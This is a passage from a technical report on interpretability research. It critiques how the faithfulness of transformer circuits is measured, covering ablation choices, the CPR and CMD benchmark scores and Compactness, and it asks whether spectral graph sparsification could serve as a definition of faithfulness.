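A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a value of 1 means that its average gap equals the model's. $f$ exceeds 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the gap, and it can also be negative. Some studies omit the $m(\varnothing)$ terms and report $m(C)/m(N)$ as a percentage.

The *KL divergence* compares the probabilities of all tokens instead of two logits. For a prompt $x$ with corrupted version $\tilde{x}$, it is

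$$D(x) = \sum_y p_N(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_N(y \mid x)}{p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})},$$

and studies report its average over the prompts. Because $D(x)$ is never negative, errors on different prompts cannot cancel, as they can in an average logit gap.

*Agreement* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer, whereas accuracy is the share on which the circuit gives the right answer. When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned CodeLlama-13B on a task of evaluating Boolean expressions, a circuit with 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, close to the full model's 82%, but it agreed with the model on only 90% of the prompts. If every answer was either true or false, the circuit must have been wrong on about 6.4% of the prompts where the model was right, and right on about 3.6% where the model was wrong. These disagreements mostly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

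### A worked example

Suppose a model can output only one of two names, and the fully ablated model gives both names equal probability on every prompt. The table compares the model with a hypothetical circuit on four prompts. A gap is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name.

| Prompt | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit's gap ÷ model's gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
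| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.462 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.126 |

The circuit and the model have the same average logit difference, so the recovered logit difference is 100%. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead gives 35%. The circuit agrees with the model on 75% of the prompts. Its average KL divergence from the model is 0.126, compared with 0.386 for the fully ablated model, a reduction of about two thirds.

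Over 90% of the circuit's divergence comes from prompt 4, where the model picks the wrong name and the circuit picks the right one. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real IOI circuits. The recovered logit difference does not reveal this failure, because the circuit's higher confidence on prompt 4 offsets its lower confidence on prompts 1 and 2.

Averaging the ratios can also mislead, because a prompt with a tiny gap can dominate the result. If the model's gap on prompt 4 were −0.01 instead of −1, the average ratio would be about −2,440%, while the ratio of the averages would be 89%.

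With a full vocabulary, the measures can disagree even on a single prompt. Suppose the model puts all its probability on the two names, and the circuit moves 90% of that probability to an unrelated word without changing the odds between the names. The circuit still recovers 100% of the logit difference, but its top answer is wrong and the KL divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

### Completeness, minimality and causal scrubbing

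All of these measures keep the circuit whole and ablate the rest of the model, so they can miss backup components. Suppose either of two heads is enough to do the same job. A circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but a researcher who uses it to predict what happens when that head is removed will get the wrong answer, because the full model still has the other head.

*Completeness* addresses this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. Wang and colleagues, who found the IOI circuit by hand, require

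$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components, where $\setminus K$ means that the components in $K$ are ablated too. *Minimality* requires every component $v$ to matter in some situation: there must be a set $K$ such that ablating $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's performance substantially. The set $K$ is necessary because of backups. If a circuit contains both of the interchangeable heads, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each head's contribution shows up only after the other is gone.

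Checking every $K$ is impractical, so researchers test a sample. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for completing years, for example, has about $3 \times 10^{20}$ subsets.

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, is stricter because it also tests what the researcher believes each component does. Suppose the researcher claims that a head's output depends only on which name occurs twice in the prompt. The test replaces that output with the head's output on a random prompt in which the same name occurs twice. If the claim is true, the model should perform as well as before. An ordinary faithfulness score only tests whether the kept components are sufficient, so a circuit can score well even if the researcher is wrong about what its components do.

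In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path from the input to the output separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) says this is often intractable, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer, and about $10^{17}$ paths through the 12 layers.

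### How the ablation changes the score

Even after choosing a measure, a researcher must decide whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace their signals with, and which positions in the text to ablate. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

To see how much this matters, they retested the hand-built IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They had ablated the nodes outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages, and had kept each of the circuit's nodes only at the text positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure:

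- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With the circuit's text positions respected, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing signals with their values on another prompt instead of with averages gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating the edges or nodes outside the circuit at every position, without the position-by-position distinction, also lowered the scores.
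- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the scores.

Ablating edges gives a higher score than ablating nodes, even though it removes more of the model. When a researcher ablates only the nodes outside the circuit, the remaining nodes can still exchange signals along edges that aren't part of the circuit. The higher edge score suggests that these extra edges reduce the logit difference on balance.

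The order of averaging also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages, the opposite of what happens in the worked example above. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

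The procedures can imply different circuits, so they are not just noisy estimates of the same thing. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries information from the input to an attention head, but the head uses only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's signal with its value on another prompt therefore doesn't affect the output. By that test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit, but it does belong if the signal is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information.

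Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery algorithms on this network. Their searches replaced signals with those from other prompts, but they compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, and no algorithm fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and had all three algorithms score edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

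The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, zeroing the removed components' outputs means that the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Replacing those outputs with their averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

### Optimal ablation

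Li and Janson try to make the choice less arbitrary in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two kinds of damage from an ablation. Ablating a component deletes what it had computed about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the replacement can also pass false information to later components, for example by causing them to process the prompt as if it were a different one. They call this second kind of damage *spoofing*.

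To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(N_a(x),\, N(x)\big),$$

where $N_a(x)$ is the model's output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the KL divergence. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower expected loss. This includes zero, the average, and the component's output on a random prompt. The proof is short: the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

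For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 Small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zeroing and 33% as much as using the average. The best 1,000-edge circuit that Li and Janson found had 62% lower loss with optimal constants than with averages. The hand-built IOI circuit also compared much better with other circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, whereas under the other ablations, smaller circuits had about 84% lower loss than the hand-built one.

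This is a good argument for optimal ablation as a measure of importance, but it does not help much with a guarantee. A guarantee for all replacements has to cover the least favourable one, but the optimal constant is the fixed replacement that gives the most favourable result. It is also optimal only for the chosen prompts and loss. The theorem does not cover replacements from a matched corrupted prompt, the usual choice in circuit discovery, because those depend on the original prompt.

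### Smaller circuits at the same divergence

Researchers can compare search algorithms once they have fixed the measure and the ablation. In 2024, Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, clearly improved on ACDC. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, it found a circuit of roughly 400 edges (98.8% of GPT-2 Small's edges removed) that was as faithful as ACDC's circuit of roughly 1,000 edges (96.8% removed).

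The gap was also wide between circuits of equal size. With 96.6% of the edges removed and 200 training examples, the average KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based approximation from Syed and colleagues. Choosing at random between the two names in the sentence gives about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than guessing. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning improved to 0.20, but EAP did not improve.

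Li and Janson introduced another mask-learning method, which found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.22. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with comparable divergence. Li and Janson used different test prompts from Bhaskar and colleagues, so these results don't show which of the two methods is better.

EAP relies on the gradient at the original prompt, which can be misleading if the gradient changes between that prompt and the corrupted one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In that paper, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits, although both shared most of their nodes with circuits found by earlier interventions. Overlap with a known circuit is therefore a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness.

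### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

A method may find the best circuit at 1% of the edges and a mediocre one at 10%, so comparing methods at a single size can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, their two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

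Joining the ten measured values of $f$ with straight lines gives an estimate of the integrals. CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is lower when the circuits' average logit difference is closer to the model's, and its ideal value is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used both scores, suggests using CMD to explain a model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

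CMD comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since it penalises a circuit for outperforming the model as well as for falling short. But it averages over prompts before taking the absolute value. The circuit in the worked example has $f = 1$, so it would contribute nothing to CMD even though it disagrees with the model on a quarter of the prompts.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection. Methods that rank components by the size of their effect will correctly include those that work against the right answer, which can lower the resulting circuit's $f$ and worsen its CMD. This penalty seems less fair when CMD is used to judge the ranking than when it is used to judge the circuit, because a circuit with the wrong logit difference is unfaithful however well the method ranked its components.

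Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four models, the largest being the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. EAP-IG did best overall. Its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in the benchmark, its CMD with Llama was 0.22. Surprisingly, ablating each edge and measuring its exact effect did much worse than EAP-IG on IOI with the small model Qwen-2.5, where the CMDs were 0.49 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have had too few examples, and note that the effects of ablating edges separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together.

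The benchmark evaluates every circuit with signals from corrupted prompts, which favors methods that search with the same ablation. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it searched with corrupted prompts, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. The benchmark's ranking of ablations may therefore partly reflect whether the search and the evaluation used the same ablation.

### When a higher score means a less faithful circuit

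The benchmark's leaderboard ranks methods by CPR. A method whose circuits reproduced the model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. In September 2026 the top method had an average score of 5.6, and the runner-up had 1.95.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the leading method, which learns a score for each edge by gradient descent. At every training step, the method picks a random circuit size $k$, softly ablates the edges outside the top $k$, and adjusts the scores to increase the right answer's lead. The final scores rank all the edges in a single order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

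Although their method leads on CPR, Arora and colleagues criticise the score. First, logit differences have no upper limit, so values of $f$ far above 1 at some sizes can make up for poor values at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the integral weights them on a linear one. Circuits with at least half the edges therefore cover half the range of the integral, while those with less than 10%, which include most published circuits for GPT-2 Small, cover only a tenth.

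Because of the weighting, even random rankings score about 0.25. Circuits built from them recover almost nothing with half the edges, but the full model necessarily has $f = 1$. The benchmark tests no sizes in between and interpolates linearly, so $f$ rises from about 0 to 1 over half the range, and the area under that line is 0.25. The same calculation gives random circuits a CMD of 0.75, close to what Mueller and colleagues measured.

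Arora and colleagues propose a score called *Compactness*. Let $A(k)$ be the share of prompts on which the circuit $C_k$ prefers the right answer to the corrupted prompt's answer. Compactness averages $A(k)$ over the logarithm of the size:

$$\frac{1}{\ln k_{\max} - \ln k_{\min}} \int A(k)\; d(\ln k).$$

Compactness cannot exceed 1, and circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the edges account for a third of the score. On the benchmark's validation prompts, Matryoshka attribution had a much higher average CPR than EAP-IG (6.59 against 1.56) but lower Compactness (0.83 against 0.93). A variant that used a different optimiser and trained more often on small circuits raised Compactness to 0.94 and still had a CPR of 5.89. So the method can find small circuits that work, but a high CPR is not evidence that it has found them. Compactness does not measure faithfulness either, because it counts a circuit's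 right answers whether or not the full model gives the same ones.

A further experiment shows how far CPR and faithfulness can diverge. Arora and colleagues trained the method with three objectives on ten tasks, using whole components instead of edges. Average CPR was 1.67 when they maximised the logit difference, 0.98 when they minimised the KL divergence from the model, and 0.96 when they minimised CMD. Compactness was 0.52 with all three objectives. Plain integrated gradients scored about 1.17 on the same tasks, so a version trained to imitate the model would rank below this simple baseline by CPR.

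### What these scores can guarantee

The preserved quantity is usually a single number, the difference between two logits, and the error is averaged over prompts. How much this average limits the error on individual prompts depends on the measure. An average KL divergence of 0.20, as in the best Edge Pruning result on IOI, means that at most a fifth of the test prompts can have a divergence above 1, because KL divergence is never negative. On any one prompt, a divergence of $D$ also means that no outcome's probability differs by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ between the circuit and the full model, by Pinsker's inequality. The recovered logit difference gives no comparable bound, because even a score of exactly 100% allows arbitrarily large errors on individual prompts if they cancel.

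These faithfulness claims hold for a finite list of prompts and one method of ablating the rest of the model. Extending them to new prompts requires either a statistical argument about how the original prompts were chosen or a proof that covers a whole region of inputs, and extending them to another ablation method requires a new test.

None of the measures limits the circuit's size in advance. CPR and CMD each combine faithfulness at ten circuit sizes into one number, so a good value describes how well a method ranks the edges and guarantees nothing about any particular circuit.

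## Can the sparsifier condition serve as a definition of faithfulness?

The most direct way to connect the two fields is to apply the spectral condition to circuits as it stands. Let $G$ be the model's computational graph, with the directions ignored and a nonnegative weight $w_e$ on each edge, and let $C$ be a circuit on the same nodes. Call the circuit faithful if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G x \le x^{\top}L_C x \le (1+\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G x \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathbb{R}^n.$$

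This definition would come with efficient algorithms and a proven bound on size. But to use it, we have to say what each part means for a neural network, and for most parts that is difficult.

### What the vector $x$ would be

In the sparsifier condition, $x$ assigns an arbitrary number to every node. It is not an input to the network, so "for every $x$" does not mean "for every prompt". A prompt enters a transformer at one node, and the model computes the values at all the other nodes.

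A researcher could still build vectors from prompts, for example by letting $x_u$ be one coordinate of component $u$'s output. The quadratic form would then sum squared differences between the outputs of connected components. A transformer never computes these differences, because each component receives the sum of the earlier outputs. Preserving the form on every such vector would therefore give little evidence that pruning preserves the model's answer.

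The condition does make sense for some neural networks. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, study a model of a brain network in which $x$ lists the neurons' firing rates and changes according to $dx/dt = Ax + b$. Their proof assumes that connections are symmetric and that each neuron's activity leaks away at least as strongly as its connections can drive it. Under those assumptions, the spectral condition preserves the eigenvalues of $A$, which determine how fast each pattern of activity fades, to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. In this model, "every $x$" means every state of the network. A transformer has no comparable matrix because it passes signals one way through nonlinear components.

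### Turning an edge into a number

The Laplacian requires one nonnegative number per edge, but an edge in a transformer carries a vector that changes with the prompt. One candidate for this number is the size of the learned weights connecting the edge's two components. This is nonnegative and the same for every prompt, but it doesn't measure whether any relevant signal passes along the edge.

A second candidate is the measured effect of ablating the edge. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives each edge the score

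$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with only $e$ ablated, $L$ is a performance measure, and here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its correct answer. These scores can be negative. They also fail to add up across a cut. Two edges that back each other up both get a weight of zero, so a cut that contains only those two has a value of zero, even though ablating both could ruin the output.

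Cuts between layers show the same problem. Suppose a researcher replaces every signal that passes from the first six layers to the later ones with its value on a corrupted prompt. The later layers then compute exactly what they would on the corrupted prompt, and the same happens for a cut after any other layer. If cut values measured joint effects, all these cuts would need the same value, but scores from separate ablations need not give them equal values.

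Gradient scores take less computation, and the sum of the signed scores estimates the joint effect, but only to first order. Taking absolute values makes the scores nonnegative but hides which contributions oppose each other. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* points out that if $L$ is the KL divergence from the original model, its gradient at the original prompt is zero, so plain gradient scoring gives every edge a weight of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also using gradients at points between the corrupted and original prompts. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with measured effects on all six tasks in that paper, but the individual estimates still had large errors.

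Circuit researchers mostly use scores to rank edges, but a ranking is not enough to define a sparsifier. Suppose two edges in a hundred have a score of 10 and the rest have a score of 1. The top two account for 17% of the total. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises their share to 67%. Whether a circuit meets the spectral condition can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Electrical networks don't have this problem, because conductance is a physical quantity.

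A method with "spectral" in its name doesn't necessarily use the sparsifier condition. *Beyond Patching* (2026) introduces "Spectral Circuit Analysis", which scores attention heads and MLP units using the singular values of gradients across paraphrased prompts, and it involves no Laplacian.

Another question is whether to build one graph per task or one per prompt. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts its method, which returns a single circuit for a task, with *attribution graphs*, whose edge weights estimate the linear effects of one component or feature on another for a single prompt. Averaging over a task can hide differences between kinds of prompt. Sun scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, sorted by the number of digits in each operand, and found that the edge rankings fell into roughly five clusters.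 Problems whose first number was longer were in a different cluster from those whose second number was longer.

A small constructed example shows that a circuit can meet the condition on the average graph but fail it on some prompts. Nodes $a$ and $b$ share an edge of weight 1. On 99% of prompts, node $h$ connects to $a$ with weight 1 and to $b$ with weight 0, and on the other 1% the two weights are swapped. In the average graph, the edge between $b$ and $h$ has weight 0.01 and a leverage score just under 0.02, so deleting it changes the quadratic form by less than 2% on any vector. On the rare prompts, the same deletion disconnects $h$ from the graph. But a circuit that meets the condition on every prompt's graph also meets it on the average graph, because the average graph's Laplacian is the average of the prompt graphs' Laplacians.

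### Deleting edges without strengthening the rest

Even once the edge weights are chosen, most sparse circuits fail the sparsifier condition simply because they keep their remaining edges at the original weights. The proof is original to this report and uses only the cuts around single nodes.

Let $W_G$ and $W_C$ be the total edge weights of the graph and the circuit. Setting $x$ to 1 at one node $u$ and 0 elsewhere turns the lower half of the condition into

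$$w_C(\{u\}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,w_G(\{u\}),$$

where each side uses the total weight of the edges at $u$. Now add up these inequalities over all nodes. Each edge has two ends, so each weight appears twice on its side, and

$$2W_C \ge 2(1-\varepsilon)\,W_G, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad W_C \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,W_G.$$

The inequality also holds for a reweighted sparsifier, but in that case it doesn't limit how many edges can be deleted, since a few strengthened edges can make up the original total weight. Without reweighting, the deleted edges can account for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that total. If all weights are equal, a circuit that meets the condition with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ must keep at least 90% of the edges.

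A circuit with 98% of the edges removed can therefore pass only if the weights are extremely uneven. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the remaining 2% must carry at least 90% of the weight, so the average kept edge must weigh at least 441 times as much as the average deleted one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is still 49. Even then the circuit could fail, because the deleted edges could include a light bridge between two clusters.

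Anderson, Gu and Melgaard (2014), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Unweighted Spectral Graph Sparsification*, study this kind of subgraph, which keeps some edges at their original weights. The upper half of the spectral condition then always holds, because deleting nonnegative terms cannot increase the sum. For the lower half, they give a greedy algorithm and prove that the subgraph it produces retains at least a certain share of $x^{\top}L_Gx$ for every $x$. The table applies their formula for that share to a graph the size of GPT-2 Small's, with 158 nodes and 11,611 connected pairs. The last column follows from the single-node argument.

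| Edges kept | Share of the quadratic form that the algorithm guarantees | Highest possible guarantee if all weights are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.06% | 2% |

At the size of a typical circuit, the guarantee says almost nothing.

The failure can also be stated in terms of the set $R$ of deleted edges. Since $L_C = L_G - L_R$, the lower half of the condition is equivalent to $x^{\top}L_R x \le \varepsilon\, x^{\top}L_G x$ for every $x$. Graph theorists call such a set *spectrally thin*. Their results usually concern thin spanning trees, which have only $n-1$ edges, while a circuit search would need a thin set containing nearly all of the graph's edges.

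Deleting even a small set of edges can remove most of the quadratic form on some vector. *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy III* (2026) shows that a graph has a thin spanning tree if every edge has a low leverage score, but that having many edges across every cut is not enough. For any positive integer $\ell$, the paper constructs graphs in which every cut has at least $k$ edges, but every spanning tree accounts for at least a fraction $\ell/(\ell+k)$ of the quadratic form on some vector. With $k = 10$ and $\ell = 990$, deleting any spanning tree removes at least 99% of the form on some vector.

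Weaker conditions allow sparser subgraphs. *A Spectral Approach to Network Design* (2020) describes a result of Bansal, Svensson and Trevisan, who showed that sparse unweighted subgraphs always exist if the error is additive. However, a subgraph can meet this condition even if it has lost a light bridge. The kept edges must still all be scaled by one common multiplier. Without it, in a graph where every node has degree $d$, an error of $\varepsilon d$ on each single-node cut would again force the subgraph to keep a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the edges.

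The inequality for total weight can be used to bound a circuit's error. Let $w_e$ be the absolute value of an edge's gradient score. To first order, ablating all the deleted edges changes the loss by the sum of their signed scores, which is at most the sum of their weights. A circuit with $W_C \ge (1-\varepsilon)W_G$ therefore has a first-order error of at most $\varepsilon W_G$. This bound can be weak because $W_G$ adds the absolute values of contributions that may largely cancel in the model.

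### Adding a constant or multiplying

Like reweighting, mean ablation compensates for the missing edges, but it adds a constant to a node's input, while reweighting multiplies the signals that remain.

Suppose ten components feed one node, and each sends a signal that averages 5 over all prompts. On a given prompt, all ten signals deviate from the average by the same amount $d$, so the node receives $50 + 10d$. If we keep one edge and mean-ablate the other nine, those nine contribute 45 and the node receives $50 + d$, which has the right average but only a tenth of the deviation. If we instead set the other nine signals to zero and multiply the kept signal by 10, the node receives $10(5+d) = 50 + 10d$, exactly as in the original.

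Suppose instead that the ten deviations are independent and only the first, $d_1$, is relevant to the task. Mean ablation gives $50 + d_1$, which keeps the relevant signal at its proper strength and removes the noise. Multiplying $d_1$ by 10 gives $50 + 10d_1$, which makes the relevant signal ten times too strong.

The two fields seem to differ most in which edges they drop. A sparsifier drops edges that the remaining ones can replace, whereas a circuit is supposed to drop edges that the task doesn't need, so strengthening the others to compensate would be a mistake. Real networks contain both kinds of edge, and a circuit search doesn't record which kind it has deleted.

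The masks in Edge Pruning already have a natural place for reweighting. The blend of original and corrupted signals that Bhaskar and colleagues use can also be written as

$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j = \tilde{y}_j + z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde{y}_j).$$

$z_{ji}$ multiplies the part of the signal that distinguishes the two prompts. A sparsifier that keeps an edge with probability $p$ sets the corresponding multiplier to $1/p$, which is greater than 1. Bhaskar and colleagues never let a mask exceed 1, so their search can temporarily weaken an edge but never strengthen it.

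Sun's *soft circuits* assign every edge a real number instead of a yes or no, like the weights in a sparsifier. The numbers are the ablation scores $c(e)$, which Sun compares across tasks but doesn't use as multipliers in a running network. They resemble the weights of the original graph $G$ more than those of a sparse $H$, since no edge is removed. To get an actual subgraph, Sun keeps the 200 highest-scoring components and drops the rest. The nearest counterpart to a sparsifier would be an unrounded Edge Pruning mask with few nonzero entries, which are allowed to exceed 1.

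### How many edges the theorems allow

According to Moore and Chaudhuri, a sampled sparsifier has $4n\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ edges on average. The coarse graph of GPT-2 Small has $n = 158$ nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* counts 32,491 edges in this graph, because each head receives three edges from every earlier component, for its queries, keys and values. A Laplacian records only the total weight between two nodes, so these edges reduce to 11,611 connected pairs.

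| | Edges |
|---|---|
| Sampling bound, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 12,798 |
| Sampling bound, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 35,551 |
| Bound of Batson and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2,187 |
| Bound of Batson and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | about 6,660 |
| GPT-2 Small, connected pairs | 11,611 |
| GPT-2 Small, queries, keys and values separate | 32,491 |
| Hand-built IOI circuit | 1,041 |
| Edge Pruning's IOI circuit | about 400 |
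| ACDC's circuit for completing years | 68 |

The sampling bound is useless at this scale, since even with an error of 50% it allows more edges than there are connected pairs of nodes. Its guarantee is also weak. Moore and Chaudhuri chose the constant 4 somewhat arbitrarily, and with 158 nodes the matrix Chernoff bound then allows a failure probability of up to 19%. Splitting each head into four nodes makes the sampling bound even looser, since the graph then has 590 nodes and about 33,000 edges, while the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is about 60,000 edges.

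The deterministic construction of Batson and colleagues does better, needing about twice as many edges as the hand-built IOI circuit at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. So the subgraphs produced under the two notions differ only moderately in size, provided the sparsifier may reweight its edges and an error of 50% is acceptable.

For larger models, both theorems guarantee sparsifiers much smaller than the full graph. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,642 nodes counted the same way. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the sampling bound is about 195,000 edges, 5% of the graph's 3.87 million, and the bound of Batson and colleagues is about 22,900. But the circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found for Boolean expressions has only 1,041 edges, too few to connect all 1,642 nodes, so it can't be a sparsifier of the whole graph, whatever weights it uses.

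Circuit pruning removes whole nodes by design. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* repeatedly deletes any node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, since such a node can't pass on information about the prompt. On a subject–verb agreement task, this rule left nothing of the plain EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges. Every dropped node violates the spectral condition, because the weight of the cut around it falls to zero.

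Comparing the circuit only with the subgraph on the same nodes would avoid this, but it would ignore every route through the deleted nodes, including any that the model relies on.

### Preserving only the input and output

Faithfulness concerns the model's output for a given input, so an intermediate attention head matters only through its effect on that output. Graph theory has a corresponding operation that preserves a network's behaviour at chosen nodes, called *terminals*, and eliminates the other nodes.

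Let $T$ be the terminals and $I$ the other nodes, and split the Laplacian into blocks accordingly. The *Schur complement* onto $T$ is

$$L_{TT} - L_{TI}\,L_{II}^{-1}\,L_{IT}.$$

The Schur complement is again the Laplacian of a weighted graph, now on the terminals alone. Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Kron Reduction of Graphs with Applications to Electrical Networks*, explain that if the terminal voltages are fixed and no current is injected elsewhere, the smaller network draws exactly the same currents at the terminals as the original. *Minor Sparsifiers and the Distributed Laplacian Paradigm* (2020) gives an equivalent description, in which the new quadratic form is the lowest energy the original network can have with those terminal voltages.

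The reduction is exact, but it creates new edges. If a central node has three neighbours, each connected only to it by a wire of conductance 1, eliminating the centre leaves a triangle of new wires, each with conductance 1/3. Dörfler and Bullo prove that two terminals share an edge after the reduction exactly when the original graph had a path between them with no other terminals on it.

In a transformer, eliminating non-terminal nodes would create edges between components that aren't connected. Two heads in the same layer never exchange signals, but if both are terminals and feed a non-terminal MLP block, eliminating the block creates an edge between them. A researcher would be wrong to read that edge as part of the mechanism.

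The result is even less informative with only two terminals, because the Schur complement is then a single edge whose conductance is one divided by the effective resistance between them. A transformer's graph already has a direct edge from the input to the output, because the final output is computed from the whole residual stream. So if reweighting is allowed, a "circuit" consisting of this one edge, suitably strengthened, preserves the response at the terminals perfectly but explains nothing about how the model works. This derivation applies only to the electrical analogue, and one rescaled edge would not normally reproduce a nonlinear transformer. But it does show that matching inputs to outputs places almost no constraint on the mechanism by itself.

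With more terminals there is something left to sparsify. *The Power of Vertex Sparsifiers in Dynamic Graph Algorithms* (2017) cites an algorithm that approximates the Schur complement onto $k$ terminals with about $k\log n/\varepsilon^2$ edges, all of them between terminals. Li and Schild (2018), in *Spectral Subspace Sparsification*, come closer to what a circuit needs, because their method can keep some of the intermediate nodes. Their guarantee is

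$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G^{+}x \;\le\; x_H^{\top}L_H^{+}x_H \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G^{+}x$$

for every $x$ in a chosen $d$-dimensional space, where $x_H$ is $x$ carried over to the smaller graph $H$. They prove that $O(d\log d/\varepsilon^2)$ edges are enough, with no dependence on the size of the original graph.

Here $x$ lists the currents flowing into and out of the network, so it serves as an input. If the chosen space contains only currents at the terminals, the guarantee covers every input to the terminals and places no direct requirement on the other nodes.

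The procedure removes edges one at a time, either by deleting an edge or by *contracting* it, which merges its two ends into one node. It contracts an edge with probability equal to the edge's leverage score, which preserves the quadratic form on average. If the score is close to 0 or 1, the procedure splits the edge into two halves and removes only one, which amounts to reweighting the edge. Keeping intermediate nodes can save many edges. A star with $n$ outer nodes has $n$ edges, but a graph on only the outer nodes needs at least a constant times $n/\varepsilon^2$ edges to approximate the star's behaviour.

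Contraction has no counterpart in ablation, because merging two heads forces them to share one value, while ablating an edge changes the input to one of them. Researchers group heads with the same role when describing a circuit, but usually after the search is over. The guarantee also requires the network to be linear and undirected.

### A definition that keeps the form of the guarantee

The table compares a spectral sparsifier with a circuit, as researchers usually test it, on the four questions that any guarantee has to answer.

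| Question | Spectral sparsifier | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What does it preserve? | $x^{\top}L_Gx$, and therefore every cut | A logit difference, a probability distribution or the choice of answer |
| Over which inputs and interventions? | Every assignment of numbers to nodes; deleted edges get weight zero, and kept edges may get new weights | A list of prompts; removed edges carry a replacement signal, and kept edges stay at their original strength |
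| With what kind of error? | Relative, in the worst case | Usually an average over prompts |
| At what size? | A limit that depends only on $n$ and $\varepsilon$; all nodes stay connected | Whatever the search returns; most nodes may disappear |

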